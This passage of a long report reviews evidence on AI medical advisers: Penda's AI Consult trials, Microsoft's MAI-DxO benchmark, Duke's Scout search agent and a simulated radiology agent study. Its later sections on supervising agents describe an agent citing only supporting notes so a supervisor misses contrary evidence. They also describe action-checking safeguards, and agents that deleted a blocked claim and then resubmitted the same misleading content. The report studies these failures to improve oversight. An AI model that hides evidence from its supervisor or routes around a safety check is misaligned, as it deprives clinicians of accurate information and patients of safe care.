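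These are relative reductions. The study's other figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. UCSF's commentary *AI-based clinical support in the real world* warns that the unusually high starting rates and a non-standard measure of diagnostic error may have inflated the reductions. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit also agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would predict. But random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

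### Better care or fuller notes?

The doctors saw only the record, so they could not tell whether a clinician had failed to ask a question or had asked it and not recorded the answer. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 in the other group.

The same care can get a better rating if the clinician's note is more complete. Suppose a clinician hears crackles in a child's chest and prescribes amoxicillin for pneumonia. If the note doesn't mention the crackles, the prescription may get the lowest score, which covers any antibiotic with "no indication based on documented findings". If an alert prompts the clinician to record them, the same prescription can score well.

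The doctors also marked specific failings in each record, which allows a partial test of this explanation.

| Failing | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Key details missing from the history | 69.1% | 58.9% |
| Relevant examination not recorded | 45.2% | 34.3% |
| No advice to the patient or follow-up plan | 62.6% | 55.4% |
| Inappropriate medication | 59.4% | 52.3% |
| Important test not ordered | 36.5% | 32.9% |
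| Main diagnosis probably wrong | 26.5% | 23.2% |
| Relevant additional diagnosis missing | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| Needed medication missing | 14.7% | 14.1% |
| Wrong dose | 13.7% | 14.1% |

Ratings improved most for the history, the examination and the advice to patients, where the rating depends directly on how much the clinician wrote down. They did not improve for doses, which appear in the prescription however short the note is, or for missing medications or additional diagnoses. Fuller notes therefore probably explain part of the benefit.

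They are unlikely to explain all of it. Clinicians with the tool also prescribed fewer inappropriate drugs and missed fewer important tests. The doctors still judged appropriateness from the note, but some changes were clearly changes in care. In one published example, a clinician saw a red alert and then deleted an antibiotic from the prescription of a toddler with simple diarrhoea.

Korom and colleagues also had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the records. Its ratings showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while the doctors' ratings showed 12.7% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference may be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people work towards it. The clinicians had been revising their notes in response to one language model, and a similar model then graded the notes.

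Researchers would have to observe the visits, as the American study with actors posing as patients did, to tell whether clinicians gave better care or only wrote fuller notes. Neither Penda study did this. Korom and colleagues got answers from follow-up calls for about 39% of visits. Among these patients, 3.8% of those in the group with the tool and 4.3% of those in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

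### The randomised trial

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was designed to measure the effect on patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced or emergency care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and two doctors judged each reported event.

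Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The best estimate is that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the result is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not establish that patients benefited.

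In a sample of 2,000 visits, doctors again rated the notes better with the tool. The odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high as without it. But the software let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into the note, so a higher-rated plan might partly be the model's own text.

Some actions that the researchers could count directly hardly changed. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, though this comparison included only 315 patients. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults assessed with the tool and 5.5% of those assessed without it, a difference that could also be due to chance. After adjustment, average spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents per patient lower with the tool, which is a small sign that prescribing did change.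 This saving was larger than the 4 cents per patient that GPT-4o cost.

### Why the crude and adjusted results differ

The crude percentages slightly favour working without the tool, with an odds ratio of about 1.08, yet the adjusted ratio favours the tool. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but their figures for each clinic suggest that it arose because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. They randomised clinicians, not patients, and at the Zimmerman clinic 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

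This matters if treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others. An invented example with two clinics shows how the result can reverse:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

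The tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but appears harmful overall because most patients in its group attended the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis largely avoids the problem by comparing patients within the same clinic. It also accounts for differences between clinicians, so that a few with many failures do not dominate the result.

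The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, and it came from the planned main analysis. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured the tool, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures", but the actual number of failures was slightly higher with the tool. The decrease appears only in the adjusted odds and was not statistically significant.

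### Benefits and harms the trial could have missed

Agweyu and colleagues chose the size of the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That is a large effect to expect from an adviser on general primary care, where many patients recover whatever the clinician does. Reliably detecting a reduction from 2% to 1.55% (an odds ratio of about 0.77) would take about 40,000 patients, according to the standard formula with the trial's own allowance for patients sharing a clinician. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it, and the researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms caused by the tool.

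The 14-day follow-up was also too short to detect some of the most plausible benefits. In one visit from the 2025 study, a red alert led the clinician to add iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses of a vomiting two-year-old. Treating anaemia or high blood pressure could help a patient for years, but leaving either untreated would probably not have counted as a treatment failure within two weeks.

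The trial began in the same network four days after the 2025 study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably already used AI Consult. If the tool had taught them to avoid certain errors, the difference between the two groups would have been smaller.

### How much good advice clinicians ignored

A panel of six family doctors reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated 91.8% of the advice as safe and appropriate or mostly so, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 716 of these 1,000 decisions unjustified. Clinicians had rejected only 232 alerts, so in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions they had followed the advice fully or partly.

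For these alerts, the notes were usually good enough to produce sensible advice, and much of the value of that advice was lost afterwards. But the review can't show how often poor notes limited the tool. If a clinician left out the fact that would have triggered an alert, there was no alert to review. The panel also hadn't met the patients, so it could rate advice as appropriate when the advice was wrong because the note left something out.

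Incomplete notes could also make uptake look worse than it was. A clinician might reject a recommended test because the patient cannot afford it, but not record that reason. The panel would then see good advice and no reason for ignoring it. So the 71.6% probably includes some cases in which the clinician had a good reason but didn't write it down.

The 2025 study provides better evidence that low uptake limited the tool's effect. The software also generated alerts for the group without the tool but hid them, so Korom and colleagues could compare how many visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert. At first, 35% to 40% of visits did in both groups. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not realise how important the alerts were. Some also completed their notes after the patient had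 left for the pharmacy, so the advice came too late.

Penda then coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 12.7% afterwards. Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts during that first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

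Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and each case was reviewed. Seven came from the group with the tool. In three of these, the tool gave advice that could have prevented or reduced the harm, but the clinician did not see it or did not follow it. One of the three involved an infant with low oxygen who died after several red alerts recommended oxygen. This happened early in the study, when the alerts did not always display reliably. In another three, the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative. In the seventh, the problem was a limited history or record. Two of the five reports from the other group also involved a limited history or record, and in the remaining three, the alerts hidden from clinicians might have helped. Twelve cases are too few for reliable percentages, and a reviewer reading the record can easily overlook a fact that nobody entered.

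Uptake had been a problem with the earlier version too. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports that clinicians fully removed a risk present in their initial notes in 8.0% of all visits reviewed, a total that includes visits whose notes contained no risk.

### Can the tool repair its own input?

AI Consult can improve the information it works from by prompting clinicians for missing details. When a clinician recorded that a ten-month-old had loose stools, a yellow alert prompted the clinician for their frequency and amount, which help show the risk of dehydration. The clinician added that the stools were small, not watery, and came every four to six hours.

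A prompt can also lead the clinician to a finding that nobody had noticed. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but his recorded heart rate was high, and a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

The record in that case already contained a clue, but the tool is less useful when the clue is missing, as the headache's sudden onset was in the first example. GPT-4o has instructions to treat severity and duration as adequately documented if the note gives either one. A note of a mild headache since yesterday could therefore get a green tick even if nobody had asked how quickly the pain began.

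In early tests, Penda's tool raised so many red alerts about gaps in the history that clinicians would have had to change their way of working drastically to avoid them. The builders didn't consider the requests unreasonable, but they raised the threshold for a red alert because clinicians who see too many alerts start to ignore them. Doctors found key details missing from 58.9% of histories even in the group that had the tool.

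Prompts also took time. In the 2025 study, clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each patient with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. In the later trial, however, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

A clinician can also clear an alert without gathering the missing information. For example, typing "neck soft" will clear an alert about a missing neck examination even if the clinician has not examined the neck. The omission would then become a false entry, and the model would treat meningitis as less likely. This is a realistic concern because clinicians elsewhere have documented examinations that observers could not confirm.

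During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. It stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. The pattern was similar for checks on the history alone. Clinicians with the tool had apparently learned to supply more facts before the tool prompted them. They may have been questioning and examining patients more thoroughly, or they may only have learned what to type.

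Neither Penda study had a group of clinicians who received only AI Consult's requests for missing facts, without its comments on diagnosis or treatment. The British trials of computer-aided diagnosis had a similar group, doctors who used only the form. A Penda study with such a group, and with observers at a sample of visits, would show how much of AI Consult's benefit comes from its requests for missing facts.

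## Microsoft's diagnostic system that chooses its own questions and tests

Penda's tool could prompt for a missing fact while the clinician ran the consultation, but Microsoft's MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator) runs the consultation itself. It starts from a two- or three-sentence summary of the case, then decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to give a diagnosis. MYCIN also chose its own questions, but it used rules that specialists had written, while MAI-DxO uses a general-purpose language model. If such a system asks good questions, the quality of its advice depends much less on what a doctor or patient thinks to mention.

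### A test in which the system has to request the facts

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of MAI-DxO and the test Microsoft built alongside it, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). SDBench uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. At each turn, the system can ask questions, order tests or give its one final diagnosis. Doctors can also take SDBench through a chat window.

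A language model called the gatekeeper, OpenAI's o4-mini, answers the requests. It has access to the whole published case, including the diagnosis, but releases a finding only in response to a request that would have produced that finding in a clinic. An order for "blood work" is too vague, so the system has to name the particular test. The gatekeeper also has instructions not to interpret results or give hints.

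Doctors and models often asked for information that the published case didn't include. At first the gatekeeper replied that it was not available, but that reply revealed which requests weren't part of the original case, much as a missing lactate test reveals a doctor's thinking. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a result consistent with the rest of the case and present it like any other. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis.

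Another model, o3, marked the final diagnoses. It accepted any diagnosis close enough to the published one that the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The researchers took test prices from an American health system's 2023 list. Questions and physical examinations cost a flat $300 per visit, and a visit ended when the system ordered a test.

### How the system chooses its next step

MAI-DxO makes a single language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diagnoses. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. The fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information and can veto expensive tests that would add little. The fifth checks that the test names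 are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After a debate, the panel agrees whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

Nori and colleagues published a transcript of the panel working on the case of a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. According to the opening summary, she also had thickened soft tissue at the back of her abdomen, in the middle of her chest, and around her heart and blood vessels. MAI-DxO asked 15 questions in three rounds about her symptoms, drugs, past operations, travel, family and earlier scans. Its leading diagnosis was then IgG4-related disease, in which the immune system causes swelling and scarring. The other two candidates were lymphoma and Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues.

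The panel ordered a blood test for the antibody IgG4 because the test is cheap and a very high level would strongly support the leading diagnosis, IgG4-related disease. It added some routine tests that could use the same blood draw. The IgG4 level was normal, so the panel moved IgG4-related disease to third place and put Erdheim-Chester disease first. It then ordered a biopsy, a genetic test on the same tissue and X-rays of the leg bones. The X-rays were cheap and could distinguish between the two leading diagnoses, since Erdheim-Chester disease often changes those bones in a typical way and lymphoma seldom does.

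The panel stops when its certainty about one diagnosis passes a threshold. The model estimates that certainty itself, so an overconfident model would stop too early. The doctor who argues against the leading diagnosis does so partly to prevent this. One version of MAI-DxO also has a budget. It estimates the cost so far and the price of each proposed test, and the panel can then cancel tests.

In another case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, o3 suspected from the timing of the symptoms that the patient had taken something in hospital, and it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and a test for toxic alcohols supported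 the diagnosis, bringing the total cost to $795.

### The results in 2025 and 2026

For the first version, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 British and American generalists with a median of 12 years' experience. They tested the models on all 304 cases but the doctors on only the 56 most recent, which the developers had kept hidden while designing the system.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
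|---|---|---|
| Doctors (56 cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO with no budget limit scored 83.9% on the same 56 cases the doctors were given. Most of those cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so the score is unlikely to come from remembering the published answers.

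Most of the ability to find the diagnosis came from o3 itself. The panel raised o3's accuracy by only about three percentage points, a gain that could be due to chance, but it cut the cost by 40%. Weaker models gained more from the panel.

The doctors' 19.9% was probably too low. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines and other outside sources, because the doctors could have found the published cases online. They also asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible, which may have made them rush. The doctors spent an average of less than 12 minutes on each case, though the journal had chosen the cases for their difficulty.

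Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, that compared MAI-DxO with doctors more fairly. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the 304 complex cases. Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. A version designed to save money scored 81% on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

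MAI-DxO was about as accurate as it had been in 2025, so the new evidence is mostly about the doctors. If the two groups of doctors were otherwise similar, reference materials closed 14 points of a 61-point gap, so the ban on looking things up explains only a modest part of the first result. Another weakness of the 2025 test was that it contained only unusually difficult cases. On the emergency cases, which address this weakness, the gap was smaller but still large, at 33 points.

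The doctors in both studies worked alone, and neither study compared MAI-DxO with specialist teams. In practice, a family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to a specialist, so the 47-point lead on the complex cases overstates how much the system would improve on what a good hospital already does.

### Does a person still have to select the facts?

In the experiment by Ravenda and colleagues, seven models scored 25 to 37 points lower when they had to collect the facts than when they received the complete case. MAI-DxO was wrong on only 17% of the complex cases, so poor questions lowered its score by at most 17 points, even if it would have scored 100% with the full file. The two tests differ in scoring and in how requests are answered, but both use cases from the same journal. The large loss that Ravenda and colleagues measured now looks like a weakness of particular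 models rather than one that every AI adviser must have.

The system can also find facts that a patient would be unlikely to volunteer, such as how little fruit they eat. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article on the *Science* paper, retells the case of a patient with months of falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

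It is less clear how much of MAI-DxO's lead over doctors comes from better questions. The doctors in the 2025 study asked an average of 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests, and they spent more per case than the version of MAI-DxO with a budget. They may have chosen less useful tests or drawn weaker conclusions from equally useful ones. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving the doctors' transcripts to the model and the model's transcripts to doctors.

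People had also selected some of the information before MAI-DxO asked its first question. The most important clue in the 63-year-old woman's case was the thickened tissue, which all three of the panel's candidate diagnoses would explain. The opening summary included it because someone had already decided to scan her and a radiologist had noticed it. A system given only her breathlessness and swollen legs would have had a much harder start, because heart failure is a far more common cause of both.

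The 2025 test also included only cases in which doctors had eventually identified a disease. Nori and colleagues point out that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test could not measure how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who didn't have one. A system that keeps looking until it finds something serious does well on such a test, but it could put many ordinary patients through unnecessary biopsies.

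### What the gatekeeper supplies for free

In the transcript of the woman's case, the gatekeeper answers more like a tidy medical record than a patient. When MAI-DxO asked her to describe her main problems "in your own words", the reply used the terms orthopnea, polydipsia and polyuria, which mean breathlessness when lying flat, great thirst and passing a lot of urine. When the system asked for her medications, the gatekeeper listed six, each with a dose and an approximate start date. When asked about earlier scans, it gave a summary of the radiology findings that included a bulky pancreatic head. Nori and colleagues say that they intended the gatekeeper's clinical language to resemble a medical record.

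Wording may be the least important of these advantages. The strongest models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested did about as well when cases were written in a patient's style, at least when the models chose from a list of answers. Completeness and accuracy matter more, because real patients often don't know their doses, and the studies of doctors' notes show the record can be wrong too.

The gatekeeper invented nine of its 15 answers about the woman, including the list of drugs she took. When MAI-DxO asked why she took one of them, desmopressin, another invented answer said that specialists had confirmed central diabetes insipidus, a hormone disorder that Erdheim-Chester disease often causes. The gatekeeper also invented the biopsy result, which described foamy cells of the kind the panel was looking for.

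The gatekeeper's access to the diagnosis doesn't necessarily mean that it leaked the answer. A real patient's disease also determines what the tests find. But a real biopsy needle can miss the diseased tissue, and a real scan can be ambiguous. An invented result that has to fit the rest of the case will probably be clearer than many real ones, so a well-chosen test is more reliably useful in the simulation than in a hospital.

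In the benchmark, test results also arrive at once and no patient is harmed. Taking tissue from beside the kidney or the aorta can cause bleeding, but the benchmark accounts for that risk only through the price of the procedure. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would have to consider risk, discomfort, waiting times and whether the local hospital offers a given test.

Doctors received the same clean answers, so these advantages don't by themselves explain why MAI-DxO beat them. But the doctors were working through a chat window, so they couldn't, as they normally would, see how ill the patient looked, feel the abdomen themselves or notice a hesitation before an answer. The gatekeeper reported physical findings on request, whereas in a clinic someone has to examine the patient competently first.

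### Patients who forget, misunderstand or conceal

The patient who drank hand sanitiser had an obvious reason to deny it, but in the simulation a direct question was enough to get the truth. How much a real patient's denial should count depends on how many people who had drunk it would admit it.

Suppose the system estimates a 20% chance that the patient drank sanitiser, and that nobody falsely claims to have drunk it. If 90% of people who had drunk it would admit it when asked, a denial lowers the chance to about 2%, and the system could reasonably look for another explanation. If only 40% would admit it, the chance after a denial is still 13%, and the system should order the toxic alcohol test anyway. With a gatekeeper whose answers are always true, a denial would lower the chance to zero.

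Microsoft developed the panel's instructions on cases with this truthful patient. One instruction is to ask whether a question could replace an expensive test, which is almost always worthwhile in the simulation. With real patients, some of the savings would lead to missed diagnoses. The system can reduce this risk by ordering a test whose result doesn't depend on the patient's honesty, but it must first identify the patient's denial as possibly false to justify the expense.

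Misunderstandings are probably more common than lies. In one question, MAI-DxO asked the woman about joint pains, morning stiffness, muscle weakness, rashes, Raynaud's phenomenon (fingers that turn white in the cold), photosensitivity and swelling of the parotid glands. A patient who doesn't recognise half of these terms may say no, and the system would then record several symptoms as absent when she had never considered them. MAI-DxO also asked four other questions at the same time. People in the Wayfinding studies liked being asked questions, but seldom answered those that came inside long replies.

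If a patient forgets to mention a drug, the omission is easier to correct, at least in principle, because a pharmacy record or a relative may identify it. But something has to prompt the system to check, and a medication list with one drug missing looks complete.

Microsoft could measure much of this without patients. It could rerun the same cases with a gatekeeper that forgets a fixed share of facts, misunderstands technical terms or denies embarrassing behaviour, and see how far accuracy falls. The panel might do better than a single model because one member looks for contradictory evidence, or worse because it replaces tests with questions.

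Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) puts more emphasis on the conversation. In one of two AMIE studies that Nori and colleagues describe, the system received journal cases as finished summaries and listed ten possible diagnoses, so it had no facts to collect. The other study also assessed the quality of its conversation, including empathy. Microsoft deliberately left such qualities out of its test and treated the gatekeeper as an oracle about the patient.

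Empathy could affect what patients disclose as well as how comfortable they feel. Someone who feels judged is less likely to admit drinking hand sanitiser, even if the system asks at the right time. SDBench scores show whether a system can choose the right questions, and ratings of AMIE's manner give some idea of whether people would want to answer, but neither directly measures whether the answers are true.

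The Fitbit study gives some reason for optimism, because interviewing users made the chatbots' diagnoses considerably more accurate even though the users presumably forgot and misunderstood things. But those users had chosen to describe their symptoms to an app, and the study did not check their answers against an independent account.

Microsoft plans to let patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston talk to MAI-DxO and to compare its assessments with those of doctors who evaluate the same patients independently. EconoTimes reports that the company has given no start date. Agreement with the doctors would be encouraging, but a patient who hides something from both could lead both to the same wrong answer. The researchers would learn more if they also compared what each patient told the system and the doctor, and followed the patients long enough to find out which account was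 right.

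## Supervising agents that gather their own information

A doctor who typed the facts into MYCIN or pasted a summary into a chatbot knew what information the adviser had, and might notice that the patient's burns or the sudden onset of a headache had been left out. An agent that searches a patient's record may read dozens of documents and then display a paragraph of advice with a few citations. The supervisor, who has to accept, change or reject the advice, often doesn't know what else the agent read or what it failed to read.

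*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, an agent in everyday use at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. Scout searches one patient's record and answers a clinician's question about it. It doesn't diagnose or recommend treatment, but clinicians may base diagnoses and treatment decisions on what it finds. In 11 months, 2,635 people used it for 80,465 tasks. Each claim in an answer has a citation that links to the note or result supporting it.

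### From the first search to the advice

Suppose a doctor asks an agent whether a patient with pneumonia can have amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The table shows what the agent might do and how much of it the supervisor could see from the answer and its citations.

| Step | What the agent might do | What the supervisor can see |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a search | Look for "penicillin allergy" in the last two years of notes | Nothing, unless the screen displays the search |
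| Open documents | Open some of the notes that match | Only the notes the answer cites |
| Discard | Set aside notes that look old or repetitive | Nothing |
| Summarise | Turn "rash as a child, cause unclear" into "penicillin allergy" | The summary, and the original wording after a click |
| Stop | Decide that it has read enough | Nothing |
| Advise | Recommend a different antibiotic | The advice in full |

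Citations are most useful for checking the summary, because the supervisor can compare it with the original note. They don't help the supervisor notice that a search was too narrow. Scout's users could at first search a patient's entire history, and they did so in 31.7% of tasks in May 2026. These searches cost a median of $1.51, versus $0.13 for a search of the last 30 days. By July, Duke had replaced the option with a two-year limit. Two years is probably enough for most questions, but the search would miss a reaction that a doctor described only in a note from 2019, and every citation in the answer could still be correct.

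A provenance log, which records what an agent searched for, opened, used and set aside, would fill most of the gaps in the table. It could also include the agent's reasons for setting a note aside, though these deserve less trust, since models often don't mention what influenced their answers. Researchers have paid less attention to how an agent reaches its answer than to whether the answer is right. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that the studies tested whether evidence could be traced and whether the process was reliable less consistently than they tested task performance.

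### Five accurate citations and a wrong conclusion

Suppose 20 notes in the patient's record bear on the penicillin allergy. Five describe the patient as allergic. The other 15 contradict this, for example by recording courses of amoxicillin that caused no reaction. The agent cites only the five, concludes that the patient is allergic and recommends a different antibiotic. The supervisor opens all five citations and finds that the agent reported each note accurately. The conclusion is still wrong, and the patient may get a less suitable drug. Checking the citations more carefully wouldn't help, because the evidence against the conclusion is in notes the supervisor doesn't know about.

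An agent can't resolve a conflict between medical notes by counting them. Doctors copy old text, so five notes, or even 15, may all repeat a single entry. One careful description of a severe reaction should outweigh any number of notes with "no known allergies" in a template. Somebody has to read at least some of the notes on each side.

If the supervisor knew about all 20 notes, reading one or two at random would probably be enough. A single random note would contradict the agent's conclusion 75% of the time, and at least one of two would do so 95% of the time.

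Random reading works much less well when the important notes are rare. Suppose the agent has left 100 notes unread, three of which matter, and the supervisor reads ten of them at random. The chance that all three important notes are among the 90 still unread is (90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98), or about 73%, so the supervisor finds at least one only 27% of the time. The supervisor would have to read 21 notes for a better than even chance and 54 for a 90% chance, and by then the agent has saved the supervisor little reading.

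Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller can't lie about a product but can keep quiet. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that keeping quiet may not help the seller. Suppose three used cars are worth $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and each owner has a certificate of the car's value. If nobody shows a certificate, buyers will pay the average, $20,000, so the owner of the best car shows one. The other two cars are worth $15,000 on average, so the owner of the $20,000 car shows one too. Buyers can then work out that the owner who hasn't shown a certificate has the $10,000 car.

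This works because the buyers know that every owner has a certificate. If some owners might have lost theirs, an owner who doesn't show one may have nothing to hide, and the owner of a bad car can benefit from that doubt. A supervisor who sees five citations has the same difficulty, because the record might contain five notes on the allergy or 20. If the log showed that 20 notes matched and the answer cited five, the supervisor would know to ask about the other 15.

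But car owners reveal their certificates because buyers' suspicion costs them money. An agent doesn't lose a sale when its supervisor is suspicious, so suspicion alone won't make it cite the other 15 notes. Its developers have to build it to disclose them.

### Documents that agents open and misjudge

An agent can also open the right document and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested six agents in a simulated radiology department in October 2026. The agents recorded whether anyone had told the treating doctors about a finding, prepared summaries for meetings about cancer patients, and updated the status of recommended follow-up scans. Three radiologists agreed on what an agent had to write, could write and must not write in each of 48 invented cases.

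For 43 of the cases, the researchers made a second version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, a letter from another hospital put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. None of these statements contained instructions to the agent, so the researchers were testing how agents handle ordinary bad information rather than an attack. Each agent worked through all 91 versions at each of three levels of safeguards, for 1,638 runs in total.

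When ordinary access permissions were the only safeguard, the agents made serious errors, meaning ones that could immediately affect the patient's care, in 14.9% of runs on the original cases and 25.0% of runs with the misleading statement. Across both versions, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. A Claude model had helped draft the scenarios, which may have favoured Sonnet.

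In the misleading cases, the agents opened the altered document in 83% of the runs with a serious error and 83% of the runs without one. A list of opened documents would not have helped a supervisor tell which runs had gone wrong. The agents cited the altered document for 58% of the serious errors they wrote into the record in these cases. A supervisor who clicked on the citation would have found the statement there as the agent had reported it.

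The researchers tried two safeguards that checked each action before it took effect. One was a set of 11 fixed rules that tested, for example, whether a cited report was current. The other was another language model, which compared the action with all the documents available to the agent.

In one case, a scan had unexpectedly shown a blood clot in the lungs, and no record showed that anyone had told the treating doctors. The previous day's chest X-ray report recorded a phone call about a different finding, fluid around the lungs. GLM-5.3 included that finding in its summary of the scan and marked it as communicated, which could have suggested that the doctors knew the scan's results. A fixed rule blocked the entry because the X-ray report belonged to another examination. The agent removed the entry and asked for someone to tell the doctors about the clot.

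| Safeguards | Runs with a serious error | Actions blocked | Justified blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | – | – |
| Fixed rules | 16.7% | 196 | 71 (36%) |
| Fixed rules and model checker | 13.2% | 595 | 191 (32%) |

The improvement from the rules alone could be due to chance, but the 6.2-point improvement from both safeguards is unlikely to be. Even with both, the agents made a serious error in 17.4% of runs on the misleading cases. The rules could confirm that a letter existed and was about the right patient, but not that it named the correct lung.

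About two thirds of the blocks were unnecessary, meaning the blocked action matched the radiologists' reference answer. With the fixed rules alone, one rule caused half of the unnecessary blocks (63 of 125). It rejected any claim about a task's status if the researchers hadn't defined a check for it. Most of these claims correctly reported that a task was complete.

Most of the model checker's blocks could be unnecessary even if it lets most correct actions through. Suppose 20 of 100 proposed actions are wrong, and the checker stops eight of those and 16 of the 80 correct ones. It has let through 80% of the correct actions, but only eight of its 24 blocks are justified. On practice cases, the real checker stopped three or four of 20 correct sequences of actions.

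Unnecessary blocks did little damage in the simulation. The agents could revise their work, and the share of tasks they completed properly didn't fall detectably. But in the collapsed-lung case, the safeguards needlessly blocked one agent's summary four times, and the agent never saved it. In a hospital, a person might have to deal with each block, and Penda's developers found that clinicians start to ignore alerts when there are too many.

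A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 runs with at least one justified block, sometimes because the agent deleted the blocked claim and then resubmitted the same misleading content. A stronger checker, tested with two of the agents, blocked about half as many actions but was no more precise and didn't reduce errors further.

### Facts that agents have but don't use

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that deal directly with patients. The Amazon researchers gave ten models the same 1,200 simulated patients, along with tools for booking appointments, refilling prescriptions and updating records. Each agent had the patient's profile, including current medications, from the start, but had to find out through conversation why the patient had made contact.

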